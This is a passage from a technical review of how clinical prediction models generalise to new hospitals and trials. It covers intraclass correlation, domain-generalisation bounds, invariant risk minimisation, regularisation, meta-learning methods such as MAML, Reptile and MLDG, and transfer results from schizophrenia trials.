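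According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, but the range is wide. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a guide for studies of heart cells, gives an example in which 200 cells, 20 from each of ten rats, have a correlation of 0.5 and amount to about 19 independent cells. Researchers also need to record which group each person belongs to. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* surveyed 536 people in 12 sections, but the final dataset did not identify each person's section, so the analysis could only give a range of effective sample sizes, from 373 for a correlation of 0.01 to 100 for a correlation of 0.10.

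The design effect applies to averages, including the average relation between a feature and the outcome, but does not directly give the uncertainty of an AUC. In the two-feature example, y times x₂ has a variance of 0.49 between groups and 1 within them, so ρ is 0.49/1.49 = 0.33. Five groups of 100 patients therefore give only about as much information about its average over all hospitals as 15 independent cases would. The relation between x₁ and the outcome is the same in every hospital, so ρ is zero and the 500 patients count as 500 independent cases.

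### Theory on groups and patients per group

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, proved a general result with the same pattern. They assumed that the training groups and the new group are independent random draws from one population of groups. With n patients in each of G groups, the difference between the average training loss and the expected loss in a new group is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

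$$a\left(\frac{\log G + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\alpha/2} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{G}}$$

Here a and b depend on how flexible the model is, and b also depends on δ. The exponent α is at most 1, and equals 1 for a common choice of model. More patients per group reduce only the first term. Halving the second requires four times as many groups. The result also requires a bounded loss that changes smoothly with the prediction. It gives an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller.

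Blanchard and colleagues designed their method for cases where unlabelled data are available from the new group. The model takes the distribution of a group's inputs as an additional input. In principle, it can match the best classifier for every group if that distribution determines how the inputs relate to the outcome. The two-feature example meets this condition. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is about 0.26 where s = 1 and −0.26 where s = −1, so the sign of s could be identified from 100 unlabelled patients more than 99% of the time. A model trained on groups of both kinds could learn to reverse its use of x₂ when the correlation is negative, and reach an AUC of 0.89 in either kind of group. At real hospitals, features may be correlated for other reasons, such as age, which would make the sign of s harder to identify. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that existing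 work had not established when this approach is effective.

An average over groups can hide complete failure in some of them. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, therefore studied the share of new groups in which a classifier's error exceeds a chosen threshold. They also assumed random draws of groups, and that at least one available classifier has an acceptable error in all of them. If researchers choose the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training group, the share of new groups where it fails is at most of the order of

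$$\frac{d\log^2 G + \log(1/\delta)}{G}$$

The quantity d, which they call the domain shattering dimension, is the largest number of groups for which the available classifiers can produce every combination of success and failure. It is small if a classifier that works in one group tends to work in the others. Even with d = 1 and a hidden constant of 1, the expression at 95% confidence exceeds 1 for four groups, so it guarantees nothing, and is about 0.24 for 100 groups. They proved a nearly matching lower limit, so no other method can do much better in general.

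Their paper includes an example in which pooling picks the wrong classifier. One classifier has an error of 0.3 in every group, while another has no errors in half the groups and an error of 0.5 in the rest. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is 0.25, even though it is no better than guessing in half the groups.

A rural clinic is not a random draw from a population of teaching hospitals. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) dropped the assumption that the new group comes from the same population as the training groups, and allowed any set of training groups and any new group. If all the training hospitals are identical and the clinic is very different, no method can guarantee a low error at the clinic. The strongest guarantee they could require was that a method do about as well in the new group as the worst classifier that fits every training group.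 If they also allowed classifiers that fail in a small fraction of the training groups, such as 1%, the total number of labelled patients required no longer grew with the number of groups, but the number of groups needed for transfer stayed the same.

They also found that, in the worst case, a few labelled patients from the new group do not reduce the data needed from the other groups. The labels help only once there are enough of them to train a model on the new group alone. In the two-feature example, five labelled patients would reveal the sign of x₂ about 94% of the time, because only that sign varies between groups, whereas the worst case allows groups to differ in any way. Meta-learning depends on having training tasks that show what tends to vary, and Gholamzadeh Khoee and colleagues list insufficient diversity among those tasks as one of its main challenges.

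Even with many groups, each may still need a minimum number of patients. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derived a minimum of the form a/G + b, where G is the number of groups, so it falls as groups are added but never below b. Zheng calculated this minimum from an upper limit on the error, so it is the number required for the guarantee, and fewer patients might still be enough. The limit on the error in new groups also contains a term for how much they differ from the training groups, which extra patients cannot reduce. Blanchard and colleagues have no such term because they treat the new group as another random draw.

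### How many groups invariance methods need

Invariance methods try to use the differences between groups that are lost when the data are pooled. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the best known of these methods, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), in 2019. It looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training group. In the two-feature example, the best weight on x₂ is positive where s = 1 and negative where s = −1, so two groups with opposite signs of s are enough to exclude x₂. If s has the same sign in all the groups, a classifier that uses both features meets the requirement and has a lower error than one that uses x₁ alone, so IRM keeps x₂.

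Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a general version of this example with many normally distributed features. They assumed unlimited patients in each group, so that any failure would be due to the method rather than small samples. For linear models, they proved that IRM excludes all the unstable features only if there are more training groups than unstable features.

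Several unstable features can be combined into one that looks stable across the training groups. For the combined feature to have the same best coefficient in every group, its weights must satisfy one equation per group. With four groups and 20 unstable features, there are four equations in 20 unknowns, so a solution exists unless the groups are related in a special way. Adding the combined feature also lowers the training error, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM) selects a classifier that includes it.

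The theorem requires more groups than unstable features, and the groups must also differ enough from each other. Specifically, no group's averages for the unstable features can equal a weighted combination of the other groups' averages, with weights that add up to 1. A copy of an existing group violates this condition.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the result on simulated data with three stable and six unstable features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy with the stable features, and 99.8% with the unstable ones as long as their relation to the outcome did not change. They then reversed that relation in the test groups. With fewer than six training groups, IRM failed about as badly as ordinary pooled training. With more than six, it came close to the best classifier that used only stable features. IRM was difficult to train even on this simple data, and often ended in the same solution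 as pooled training unless they tuned it carefully.

A non-linear classifier can almost satisfy IRM's requirement and use only stable features for nearly all training patients, but also use unstable features in groups sufficiently unlike the training groups. Its accuracy in those groups can fall almost to zero if the relation between the unstable features and the outcome is reversed. This has been proved by constructing such a classifier, but the proof does not show that training would normally find one.

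More recent statistical methods also depend on differences between groups. In simulated examples from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), data from two groups were consistent with two possible sets of stable features, and adding a third group showed which set was correct. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) gives conditions under which the stable features can be identified. One condition is that an unstable feature that is wrongly included must be related to the outcome differently in at least two groups. Hospitals that follow the same protocol, like the seven in Sichuan, may therefore provide little evidence about which features are stable.

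When datasets are small, the best classifier for each group is also uncertain. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls IRM "doubly underspecified" in practice, because researchers have only some of the possible groups and a limited number of examples from each.

### What regularisation can and cannot do

Regularisation reduces overfitting to individual patients by penalising large weights. Among 400 patients, a useless feature will typically have a correlation of about 0.05 with the outcome by chance. A moderate penalty can remove most such features while keeping those strongly correlated with the outcome. But x₂ has a correlation of 0.57 with the outcome in groups where s = 1, so the penalty would probably keep it.

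Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, does not help in the two-feature example. With plenty of data and both features on their original scale, it shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the order of the patients does not change. The AUC stays at 0.89 where s = 1 and 0.35 where s = −1, however strong the penalty.

The lasso, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and can set some to zero, may worsen generalisation to new groups. As the penalty increases, it first drops x₁, the weaker feature in the training groups. Over a range of penalties the model uses only x₂, and its AUC is 0.16 in a group where x₂ has the opposite sign.

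Regularisation can even make a model rely on an unstable feature it would otherwise ignore. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression with a core feature, which determines the outcome apart from noise, and a spurious feature, which is only correlated with the core one. In a picture of a boat on blue water, for example, the boat is the core feature, and once it is known, the water adds no information about the outcome. Regression without a penalty therefore gives the spurious feature no systematic weight. Ridge regression does give it weight, because spreading weight over correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one.

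They proved that the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Researchers who tune the penalty on a random split may therefore choose a model that relies on the background. Removing the penalty would not solve the problem in the two-feature example, because x₂ adds information about the outcome in the training groups even when x₁ is known.

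## How a meta-learned initialisation is trained and used

If a new hospital can supply the outcomes of a few patients, say twenty, researchers can fine-tune the model by training it further on those patients. Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in small steps that each reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. A network that starts from random weights would overfit such a small dataset. A meta-learned initialisation is a set of starting weights trained over many tasks so that a few steps on the twenty patients may be enough. Researchers can also fine-tune weights produced by joint training, but joint training minimises the loss before fine-tuning, while most meta-learning methods aim for a low loss after it.

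### The MAML algorithm

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method, MAML. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If each task is one hospital, a round of training has four steps:

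1. Pick a hospital at random and draw two separate sets of its labelled patients, a support set and a query set.
2. Copy the starting weights θ and adapt the copy to the support set. With one step of size α, the adapted weights are θ′ = θ − α∇L_S(θ), where L_S is the loss on the support set.
3. Calculate the loss of the adapted model on the query set, L_Q(θ′).
4. Change the starting weights θ so that this query loss would have been lower, and discard the adapted copy.

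In practice each round averages over several tasks. Over all tasks i, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_{Q,i}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S,i}(\theta)\big)$$

At a new hospital only the second step remains. Its labelled patients form the support set, and the adapted model makes the predictions.

Step 4 needs the gradient of the query loss with respect to the starting weights, which affect that loss only through the adaptation. By the chain rule, this gradient is

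$$\nabla_\theta L_Q(\theta') = \big(I - \alpha H_S(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_Q(\theta')$$

Here I is the identity matrix and H_S, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss, which describes how the adaptation step would change if the starting weights changed. Each further adaptation step adds another factor of this kind. Standard software can multiply by the Hessian without storing it, but this is still a large part of MAML's computation.

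### First-order MAML and Reptile

First-order MAML leaves out the Hessian and applies the gradient of the query loss at the adapted weights directly to the starting weights. Finn and colleagues compared it with full MAML on miniImageNet, a benchmark in which a model sorts photographs into five classes it has never seen. With one labelled photograph per class, accuracy was 48.1% for the first-order version and 48.7% for full MAML. With five per class, the figures were 63.2% and 63.1%. Leaving out the Hessian made the computation about a third faster. They suggest the omission matters little because the type of network they used is almost linear over short distances, which makes most second derivatives close to zero.

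Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed a still simpler method, Reptile. It takes several steps on one task to reach adapted weights θ̃, and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards them:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon(\tilde\theta - \theta)$$

If a weight starts at 2, adaptation moves it to 5, and ε is 0.1, its new starting value is 2.3. Reptile needs no query set, which helps when a hospital has only 40 labelled patients.

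Reptile is the same as joint training when it takes one adaptation step per task, but differs with more steps because each gradient depends on the steps before it. Nichol and colleagues showed that, for a small step size α, the average update of MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile has two main parts. The first reduces the average loss over tasks, as joint training does. The second makes gradients from different batches of the same task point in more similar directions, so that a step on one batch also lowers the loss on another. For k batches per task, the weight of the second part relative to the first is 2(k−1)α for MAML, (k−1)α for first-order MAML and ½(k−1)α for Reptile. The second part improves generalisation within a task. If each task is a hospital, this means generalisation to new patients at a hospital the model has already adapted to.

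Methods that use a query set need to keep it separate from the examples used for adaptation. In one experiment by Nichol and colleagues, first-order MAML worked well with up to four adaptation steps when all batches came from one small pool of images. Its accuracy dropped at the fifth step, when the final batch began to repeat images the model had already adapted to. Reptile was not sensitive to this overlap.

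*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that Reptile takes less time and memory than MAML, but has a weaker theoretical basis and may perform slightly worse in some settings. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) uses Reptile instead of MAML because it needs less computation and performs similarly. One of the small human studies discussed later also uses a variant of Reptile.

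### An example with one parameter

A model with a single weight θ shows how these methods differ. Suppose each task has the loss ½h(θ − c)², where c is the best weight for that task and h sets how steep the loss is. Task A has h = 1 and c = 0, and task B has h = 0.2 and c = 10. The step size α is 0.5.

The gradient is h(θ − c), so one step multiplies the distance to c by 1 − αh. This is 0.5 for task A and 0.9 for task B, which therefore adapts much more slowly. Joint training minimises the sum of the losses at θ, which gives an average of the two values of c weighted by h:

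$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 10}{1 + 0.2} = 1.67$$

MAML minimises the sum of the losses after the step. The weights become h(1 − αh)², or 0.25 for A and 0.162 for B:

$$\theta_{\text{MAML}} = \frac{0.25 \times 0 + 0.162 \times 10}{0.25 + 0.162} = 3.93$$

The same kind of calculation gives the other starting weights. The losses below are totals for the two tasks.

| Method | Starting weight | Loss before adaptation | Loss after one step |
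|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1.67 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Reptile, two steps per task | 2.02 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| First-order MAML | 2.65 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Reptile, five steps per task | 2.97 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| MAML | 3.93 | 11.4 | 4.9 |

MAML starts closer to task B because a single step can correct much of the error on task A but little on task B. Its loss is the highest before adaptation and the lowest afterwards.

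*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) proves a more general result for linear regression. MAML has a large advantage over joint training only if some tasks adapt much more slowly than others, and if the best weights for the slow tasks lie close together and far from those for the fast tasks. In one simulation that met these conditions, with a fivefold difference in steepness, joint training left about three times as much avoidable error after adaptation as MAML did. If tasks A and B had the same steepness, both methods would start at 5.

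The advantage also depends on support set size. A small support set gives a noisy gradient, and the noise is worse in the steeper task, which is a reason to start closer to task A. With five support patients per task, MAML's starting weight is 3.17 instead of 3.93, according to the formula from Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai.

### Adapting to a distant group

Suppose a new hospital has h = 1 and c = 30, far outside the range of the training tasks. One step halves the distance to c, leaving an error of 14.2 from the joint-training start and 13.0 from the MAML start. After five steps, 1/32 of the distance remains, and the errors are 0.89 and 0.81.

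MAML's error is 8% smaller in both cases, but only because its starting weight happens to be 2.27 closer to 30. For a hospital with c = −30, the joint-training start would give the smaller error after one step, 15.8 compared with 17.0. Neither start contains any information about such a distant hospital, so nearly all the improvement comes from the new labels.

The labels are also the main source of error once the model has taken several steps. The calculation above assumes that they determine c exactly, but an estimate from twenty patients might be 25 instead of the true 30. Five steps would then leave an error of about 5.7 from either start, and further steps would only bring the model closer to 25. The initialisation matters more when adaptation is slow. If the new hospital had h = 0.2, five steps would leave errors of 16.7 and 15.4.

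### What the starting weights can store

After k steps, the adapted weight in this example is a weighted average of the starting weight and the estimate ĉ from the support set:

$$\theta_k = (1-\alpha h)^k\,\theta + \big[1-(1-\alpha h)^k\big]\,\hat c$$

Adapting a meta-learned initialisation to a new task combines prior knowledge with new data, as a Bayesian estimate does. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes the knowledge shared across tasks as a prior for learning each new one. Fewer adaptation steps keep the model closer to this prior, which limits overfitting to the support set but also limits how far the model can adapt.

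A useful prior for the earlier two-feature example would include the stable feature x₁ but leave the sign of the weight on x₂ undecided. If that sign is positive in half the training groups and negative in the other half, MAML gives a linear model a starting weight of zero on x₂. A few labelled patients from a new group can then move the weight in the right direction. Joint training also gives x₂ a weight of zero, so MAML's starting weight on x₂ is no better than joint training's.

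The starting weights of a neural network can store more than an average, because its early layers compute features from the inputs and later layers combine them. Finn and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had to reproduce sine waves of different heights and horizontal shifts, each from a few points. In a version by Nichol and colleagues, the waves average to zero everywhere, so joint training learns a flat line. Networks trained with MAML and Reptile also start with a nearly flat line, but they closely follow the whole wave after fine-tuning on ten points. In the original version, MAML could fill in half of a wave when all the points came from the other half. Its starting weights therefore contained information about the shape of sine waves that did not show in its initial predictions.

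This is a favourable case, because every task has exactly the same form and new tasks can be generated without limit, neither of which is true for hospitals.

### Feature reuse

MAML could work because its starting weights make it easy to learn new features, or because they already contain features that suit new tasks. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested this by freezing parts of a trained network during adaptation. When all the layers could adapt, accuracy on miniImageNet was 46.9% with one labelled photograph per class and 63.1% with five. When only the final layer could adapt, accuracy was 46.3% and 61.0%. The earlier layers' outputs also barely changed during normal adaptation.

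In a further test, the final layer was removed after training. The network classified each new photograph by comparing its features with those of the labelled ones, without changing any weights. Accuracy was 48.0% and 62.2%, about the same as MAML's, so most of MAML's success on this benchmark came from reusing features.

The finding may not apply to hospitals. In miniImageNet, the new classes come from the same collection of photographs as the training classes, so features such as edges and textures should still be useful. The five outputs also stand for different classes in each task, so the final layer has to change. A mortality model's output means the same thing at every hospital, but its inputs may differ. If a hospital's monitors give different readings, as in the earlier sepsis example, the early layers may need correcting rather than the final one. Raghu and colleagues note that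 they mainly studied benchmark datasets.

In *BOIL*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) challenged the idea that reusing features is enough. Their method instead changes the features for each new task, adapting every layer except the last. Networks trained on photographs of cars had to classify miniImageNet photographs from five examples per class. BOIL was 44.5% accurate and MAML 30.6%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the networks were trained on birds and tested on cars, BOIL was 47.3% accurate and MAML 41.2%. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their training settings suited BOIL better than MAML, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. *Meta-ticket* (2022) also concludes from such results that feature reuse may be a poor strategy for datasets unlike those used in training.

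BOIL's results support letting early layers adapt when the inputs have changed. But a few dozen patients may be too few to adjust so many weights reliably, and we cannot determine from experiments on photographs how many patients would be enough.

### Overfitting to tasks

A meta-learned initialisation can overfit to the training tasks and to the examples within each task. *Meta-Learning Initializations for Image Segmentation* (Hendryx, Hein and colleagues, 2019) divides the generalisation gap into a part due to having only some of the possible tasks and a part due to having only some of the examples in each task. If each task is a hospital, the first part corresponds to overfitting to groups and the second to overfitting to patients.

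Meta-learning is meant to save data, but Gholamzadeh Khoee and colleagues caution that it often needs a large number of tasks to perform well. MiniImageNet's 64 training classes can form about 7.6 million different five-class tasks, though these overlap heavily. A study with four hospitals, one of them held out, has only three training tasks if each hospital is one task. Predicting ten outcomes at each of the three hospitals would give 30 tasks, but still only three examples of how hospitals differ.

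**Near-identical tasks.** When tasks hardly differ, the best strategy during training is to adapt very little. Suppose the best weights of the training hospitals vary around the starting weight with variance τ², and a support set estimates a hospital's best weight with error variance v. On average, the best fraction of the distance to move towards the estimate is

$$f = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v}$$

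With v = 25, this is 80% if τ² is 100 but 4% if τ² is 1. If a new hospital's best weight is 30 away, moving 80% of the way leaves an average distance of 6, and moving 4% leaves about 29. Versions of MAML that also learn the step size could therefore learn to adapt too little.

Researchers can draw a thousand support and query sets from a single hospital and treat each pair as a task. All of these tasks have the same best weight, so the between-task variance τ² is zero. The support sets differ only by sampling noise, so it is best not to adapt to them at all. Resampling can make a model less sensitive to the choice of patients, but the tasks contain no example of a shift between hospitals, however many are drawn.

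A flexible network may recognise each training hospital from its data, for example from how the hospital rounds laboratory results, and memorise the right predictions for it. The query loss is then low even if the network ignores the support set. At a new hospital, the network has no memorised predictions and has not learned to use the support set's labels. Image benchmarks make memorisation harder by changing which output stands for which class from task to task, so the network has to use the support set to match outputs to classes. A clinical outcome has a fixed meaning, so a model of hospital mortality lacks this protection.

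Testing on new patients from the training hospitals would not reveal any of these failures. Hoppmann and Scholz describe a two-level split, in which researchers set aside whole tasks and then divide each one into examples for adaptation and testing. For hospitals, this means testing on those that supplied no training tasks, not even for other outcomes.

### Why adaptation needs labels

The support loss compares predictions with known outcomes, so a new hospital without known outcomes cannot supply the gradient for step 2 of MAML. Reptile also needs known outcomes to adapt to a new hospital. A published accuracy for MAML "on new tasks" is normally measured after the model has used labels from those tasks, so it does not measure how well the model would do at a hospital without labels.

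Without adaptation, MAML's starting weights could perform worse than jointly trained weights, because MAML's objective does not include the loss before adaptation. In the one-parameter example, that loss was 11.4 for MAML and 8.3 for joint training. Reptile's starting weights were closer to the jointly trained weights and had a loss of 8.4 to 9.4.

Researchers can still fine-tune the meta-learned weights on the training hospitals and apply the resulting model to the new one. The initialisation then affects only how the model learns from the training hospitals. If the model has a single best solution, as logistic regression with a ridge penalty does, training to convergence gives the same weights from any starting point. A neural network can reach many solutions with similar training loss, so its starting weights can affect how well it performs at a new hospital. But any improvement would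 come from using the same training data differently, and a change in regularisation or training time might achieve as much. To test this, researchers need to compare the model with one trained jointly on the same data and tuned equally carefully.

Some other methods adapt to a new group using unlabelled data, as in the earlier handwriting example. Their results are in a later section.

### MLDG and simulated held-out groups

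Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, changed the MAML procedure so that the final model needs no labels from the new group. Their method, MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation), simulates a held-out group in every round of training. MAML takes its support and query sets from the same task, but MLDG takes them from different groups:

1. Divide the training groups at random into simulated training groups and simulated held-out groups. *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) describes a version that holds out one group per round.
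2. Calculate the loss F on the simulated training groups and take a trial step, θ′ = θ − α∇F(θ).
3. Calculate the loss G of the resulting model on the simulated held-out groups.
4. Update the original weights θ to reduce F(θ) + βG(θ′), where β is the importance given to the held-out loss.

After training, researchers apply the model to the new group unchanged. For a small trial step, the objective is approximately

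$$F(\theta) + \beta\,G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary pooled training. The third favours weights at which the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that lowers the loss on one set of groups also lowers it on the other. Reptile has a similar term for batches from the same task, but here the term compares different groups, so training includes real differences between them.

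Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, a set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.2% for pooled training and 70.0% for MLDG. With the trial step set to zero, it was 67.9%, so most of the improvement came from simulating new groups. Accuracy rose most on sketches, from 53.1% to 59.0%. Every model started from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and the three training styles supplied thousands of images, so the result is weak evidence of how MLDG would perform with data from a few hundred patients.

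MLDG can learn only from the differences among its training groups. Suppose it trains a linear model with squared loss on the two-feature example. If all the training groups have s = 1, so does every simulated held-out group, and MLDG produces the same model as pooled training. In the earlier case of seven groups with s = 1 and one with s = −1, pooled training gave x₂ 0.86 times the weight of x₁. With α = 0.5, β = 1 and one simulated held-out group per round, MLDG reduces this ratio only to 0.84, and the AUC in a new group with s = −1 stays at 0.46. The reduction is small because the simulated held-out group has s = 1 in seven out of eight rounds, so using x₂ still reduces its loss.

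## Evidence from applying models across clinical trials

Researchers have trained models on one clinical trial and tested them on another to measure how much performance drops. Trials of similar drugs often share diagnostic criteria, rating scales and timetables, so they should differ from one another less than ordinary hospitals do. A model that fails to transfer between trials would probably perform poorly in routine care too.

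In the best-known test, *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used five trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which people with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks.

### Five antipsychotic trials

Each trial compared an antipsychotic with a placebo and rated 30 symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale. Remission meant that eight core symptoms were all mild or absent. The trials enrolled 1,962 patients at 194 sites on four continents, and 1,513 of them had a rating at four weeks.

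| Trial | Patients with outcomes | In remission at four weeks | Average symptom score at the start (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first episode | 321 | 47.4% | 103.0 (14.3) |
| Adults, chronic illness, first trial | 430 | 30.0% | 92.4 (13.0) |
| Adults, chronic illness, second trial | 481 | 31.8% | 92.9 (10.9) |
| Older adults | 99 | 24.2% | 91.1 (8.8) |
| Teenagers | 182 | 31.9% | 90.0 (13.1) |

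The models had 217 predictors, including psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, and whether the patient received the drug or the placebo. Chekroud and colleagues used the elastic net, a form of regression that combines the ridge and lasso penalties described earlier. For each model they tried 400 combinations of penalty settings and kept the one that did best in repeated tenfold cross-validation. They then calculated balanced accuracy in four ways.

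| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the training patients | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| From one trial to another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| From four trials to the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Balanced accuracy fell by 0.18 between the training patients and patients in a new trial. Two-thirds of this fall (0.12) was optimism, the loss on unseen patients from the same trial, and the other 0.06 was shift loss, the further loss in a new trial. On unseen patients from the same trial, the models were only 0.10 better than guessing, so there was little room for a further fall. The pattern was similar for other definitions of improvement and for random forests, which overfitted the training patients even more.

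In an interview for PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud attributed the drop to models learning the idiosyncrasies of a small dataset. This could mean overfitting to individual patients or to a whole trial.

The figure of 0.60 may be too high, because Chekroud and colleagues chose the penalty settings and measured performance on the same cross-validation folds. The best score among 400 settings is usually partly due to luck. If 0.60 is too high, optimism was more than 0.12 and shift loss was less than 0.06.

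The results for single trials are also imprecise. Only 24 of the older adults were in remission, so a balanced accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06 in that trial. The standard error is about 0.025 in the largest trial, so even there a model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.54 would often fail to beat chance by a statistically significant margin. The average of 0.54 is therefore more informative than the count of 3 in 20.

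### Why pooling four trials did not help

Training on four trials instead of one raised the average number of training patients from about 300 to 1,210 and let the models learn from differences between trials. But the average balanced accuracy in a new trial was 0.54 either way.

One possible reason is that the relation between the predictors and remission differs so much from trial to trial that extra trials add little. Another is that even four trials provided too little data for 217 predictors. The trials of older adults and teenagers each had fewer patients than predictors, and the trial of older adults had nine predictors for every patient in remission. A regression without a penalty could have fitted those patients' outcomes perfectly. The largest pooled training set had about 490 patients in remission, or 2.3 per predictor, far fewer than in the dialysis and Dhaka studies.

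### Three explanations and a missing comparison

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer. First, patients may differ too much between trials, because the diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. Second, the trials may have recorded too little information or the wrong kind, since the data did not cover patients' social circumstances, for example. Third, outcomes may depend on the context, such as how a trial recruits patients or which drug it tests. A model trained on a single trial cannot learn the effect of anything that is the same for every patient in that trial.

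Differences between patients are unlikely to fully explain the poor transfer, because it occurred even between the most similar trials. Transfer beat chance for only three pairs, all from the three trials of adults aged 18 and over, and this result did not hold consistently for other definitions of improvement. The weak performance within trials suggests that the predictors contain little information, or that there were too few patients for the models to extract it. But the design cannot separate the effect of different patients from that of a different context, because both change whenever the trial changes.

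The design also does not show how well pooled models would have performed on other patients from the trials they were trained on. To test this, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, pooled patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials in the same data archive and drew the training and test sets at random. They kept both sets the same size as those used by Chekroud and colleagues.

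They began with 33 predictors: the 30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient received an antipsychotic. They then added columns of random numbers until there were as many predictors as in the original study.

| Model | 33 predictors | With random columns added |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The elastic net with random columns had the same average balanced accuracy as the original models in new trials, although no trial was new to it. Too many useless predictors could therefore explain the original result without any shift between trials. This is not proof, because the real predictors may contain some information that random numbers lack. Hieronymus and colleagues also acknowledge that differences between trials may have played a part.

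Their result makes the 0.60 from cross-validation harder to explain. If a model trained on more than 1,000 patients with 217 predictors reaches only 0.54 without a shift, models trained on a few hundred patients should not reach 0.60. The choice of penalty settings may have inflated that figure. Each trial may also contain patterns that help predict outcomes for its own patients but not for those in other trials, in which case the shift did reduce performance. The published averages are consistent with either explanation.

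Hieronymus and colleagues also held out each of the 18 trials in turn, using the 33 predictors and a combination of five kinds of model. In 16 trials, balanced accuracy was within the 95% range for random test sets of the same size. About 17 would be expected with no distribution shift, so there was little sign that the shift reduced accuracy, although the ranges for small trials are so wide that a moderate loss could go undetected. On three further trials without a placebo group, the combined model's balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.63 on random test sets from the original 18.

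### Better transfer between two psychosis trials

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, found that models transferred better between two trials whose patients differed widely. The 594 patients from CATIE, an American trial, had established schizophrenia and an average age of 41. The 323 patients from EUFEST, a European trial, were in a first episode of psychosis and had an average age of 26. After three months, 30.5% of the CATIE patients and 67.8% of the EUFEST patients were in remission. The models used 91 predictors that both trials had recorded.

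| Training trial | Balanced accuracy in CATIE | Balanced accuracy in EUFEST |
|---|---|---|
| CATIE | 69.0% (cross-validation) | 63.5% |
| EUFEST | 65.7% | 62.4% (cross-validation) |

The CATIE model's performance fell by 5.5 percentage points when it was applied to EUFEST, while the EUFEST model's rose by 3.3 points when it was applied to CATIE. One group may be harder to predict than the other, so comparing each imported model with the local one is more informative. The imported model did 1.1 points better than the local model in EUFEST and 3.3 points worse in CATIE. The CATIE model's performance therefore probably fell mostly because EUFEST patients were harder to predict. However, the local EUFEST model was trained on only 323 patients, and a larger local dataset might have shown a greater loss from transfer.

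Coutts and colleagues also tested the CATIE model on 83 patients from seven CATIE sites that had supplied no training data. Balanced accuracy was 72.6%, which gave no sign that accuracy drops at new sites, but only about 25 of these patients were in remission.

The model's probabilities transferred less well than its classifications. The average difference between predicted and observed rates rose from 0.16 in CATIE to 0.23 in EUFEST, where the CATIE model overestimated the risk that a patient would not recover. This error is expected when the remission rate more than doubles between trials. Coutts and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model for each population before using it.

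### Why the two psychosis studies differ

Both studies predicted the same kind of remission, but they differed in several other ways.

| | Chekroud and colleagues | Coutts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time of outcome | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| Patients in each trial | 99 to 481 | 323 and 594 |
| Predictors | 217 | 91, including two cognitive tests |
| Patients on placebo | Some | None |
| Standard deviation of symptom score at the start | 8.8 to 14.3 | 17.8 and 20.0 |
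| Choice of settings and measurement of performance | On the same folds | On separate folds |

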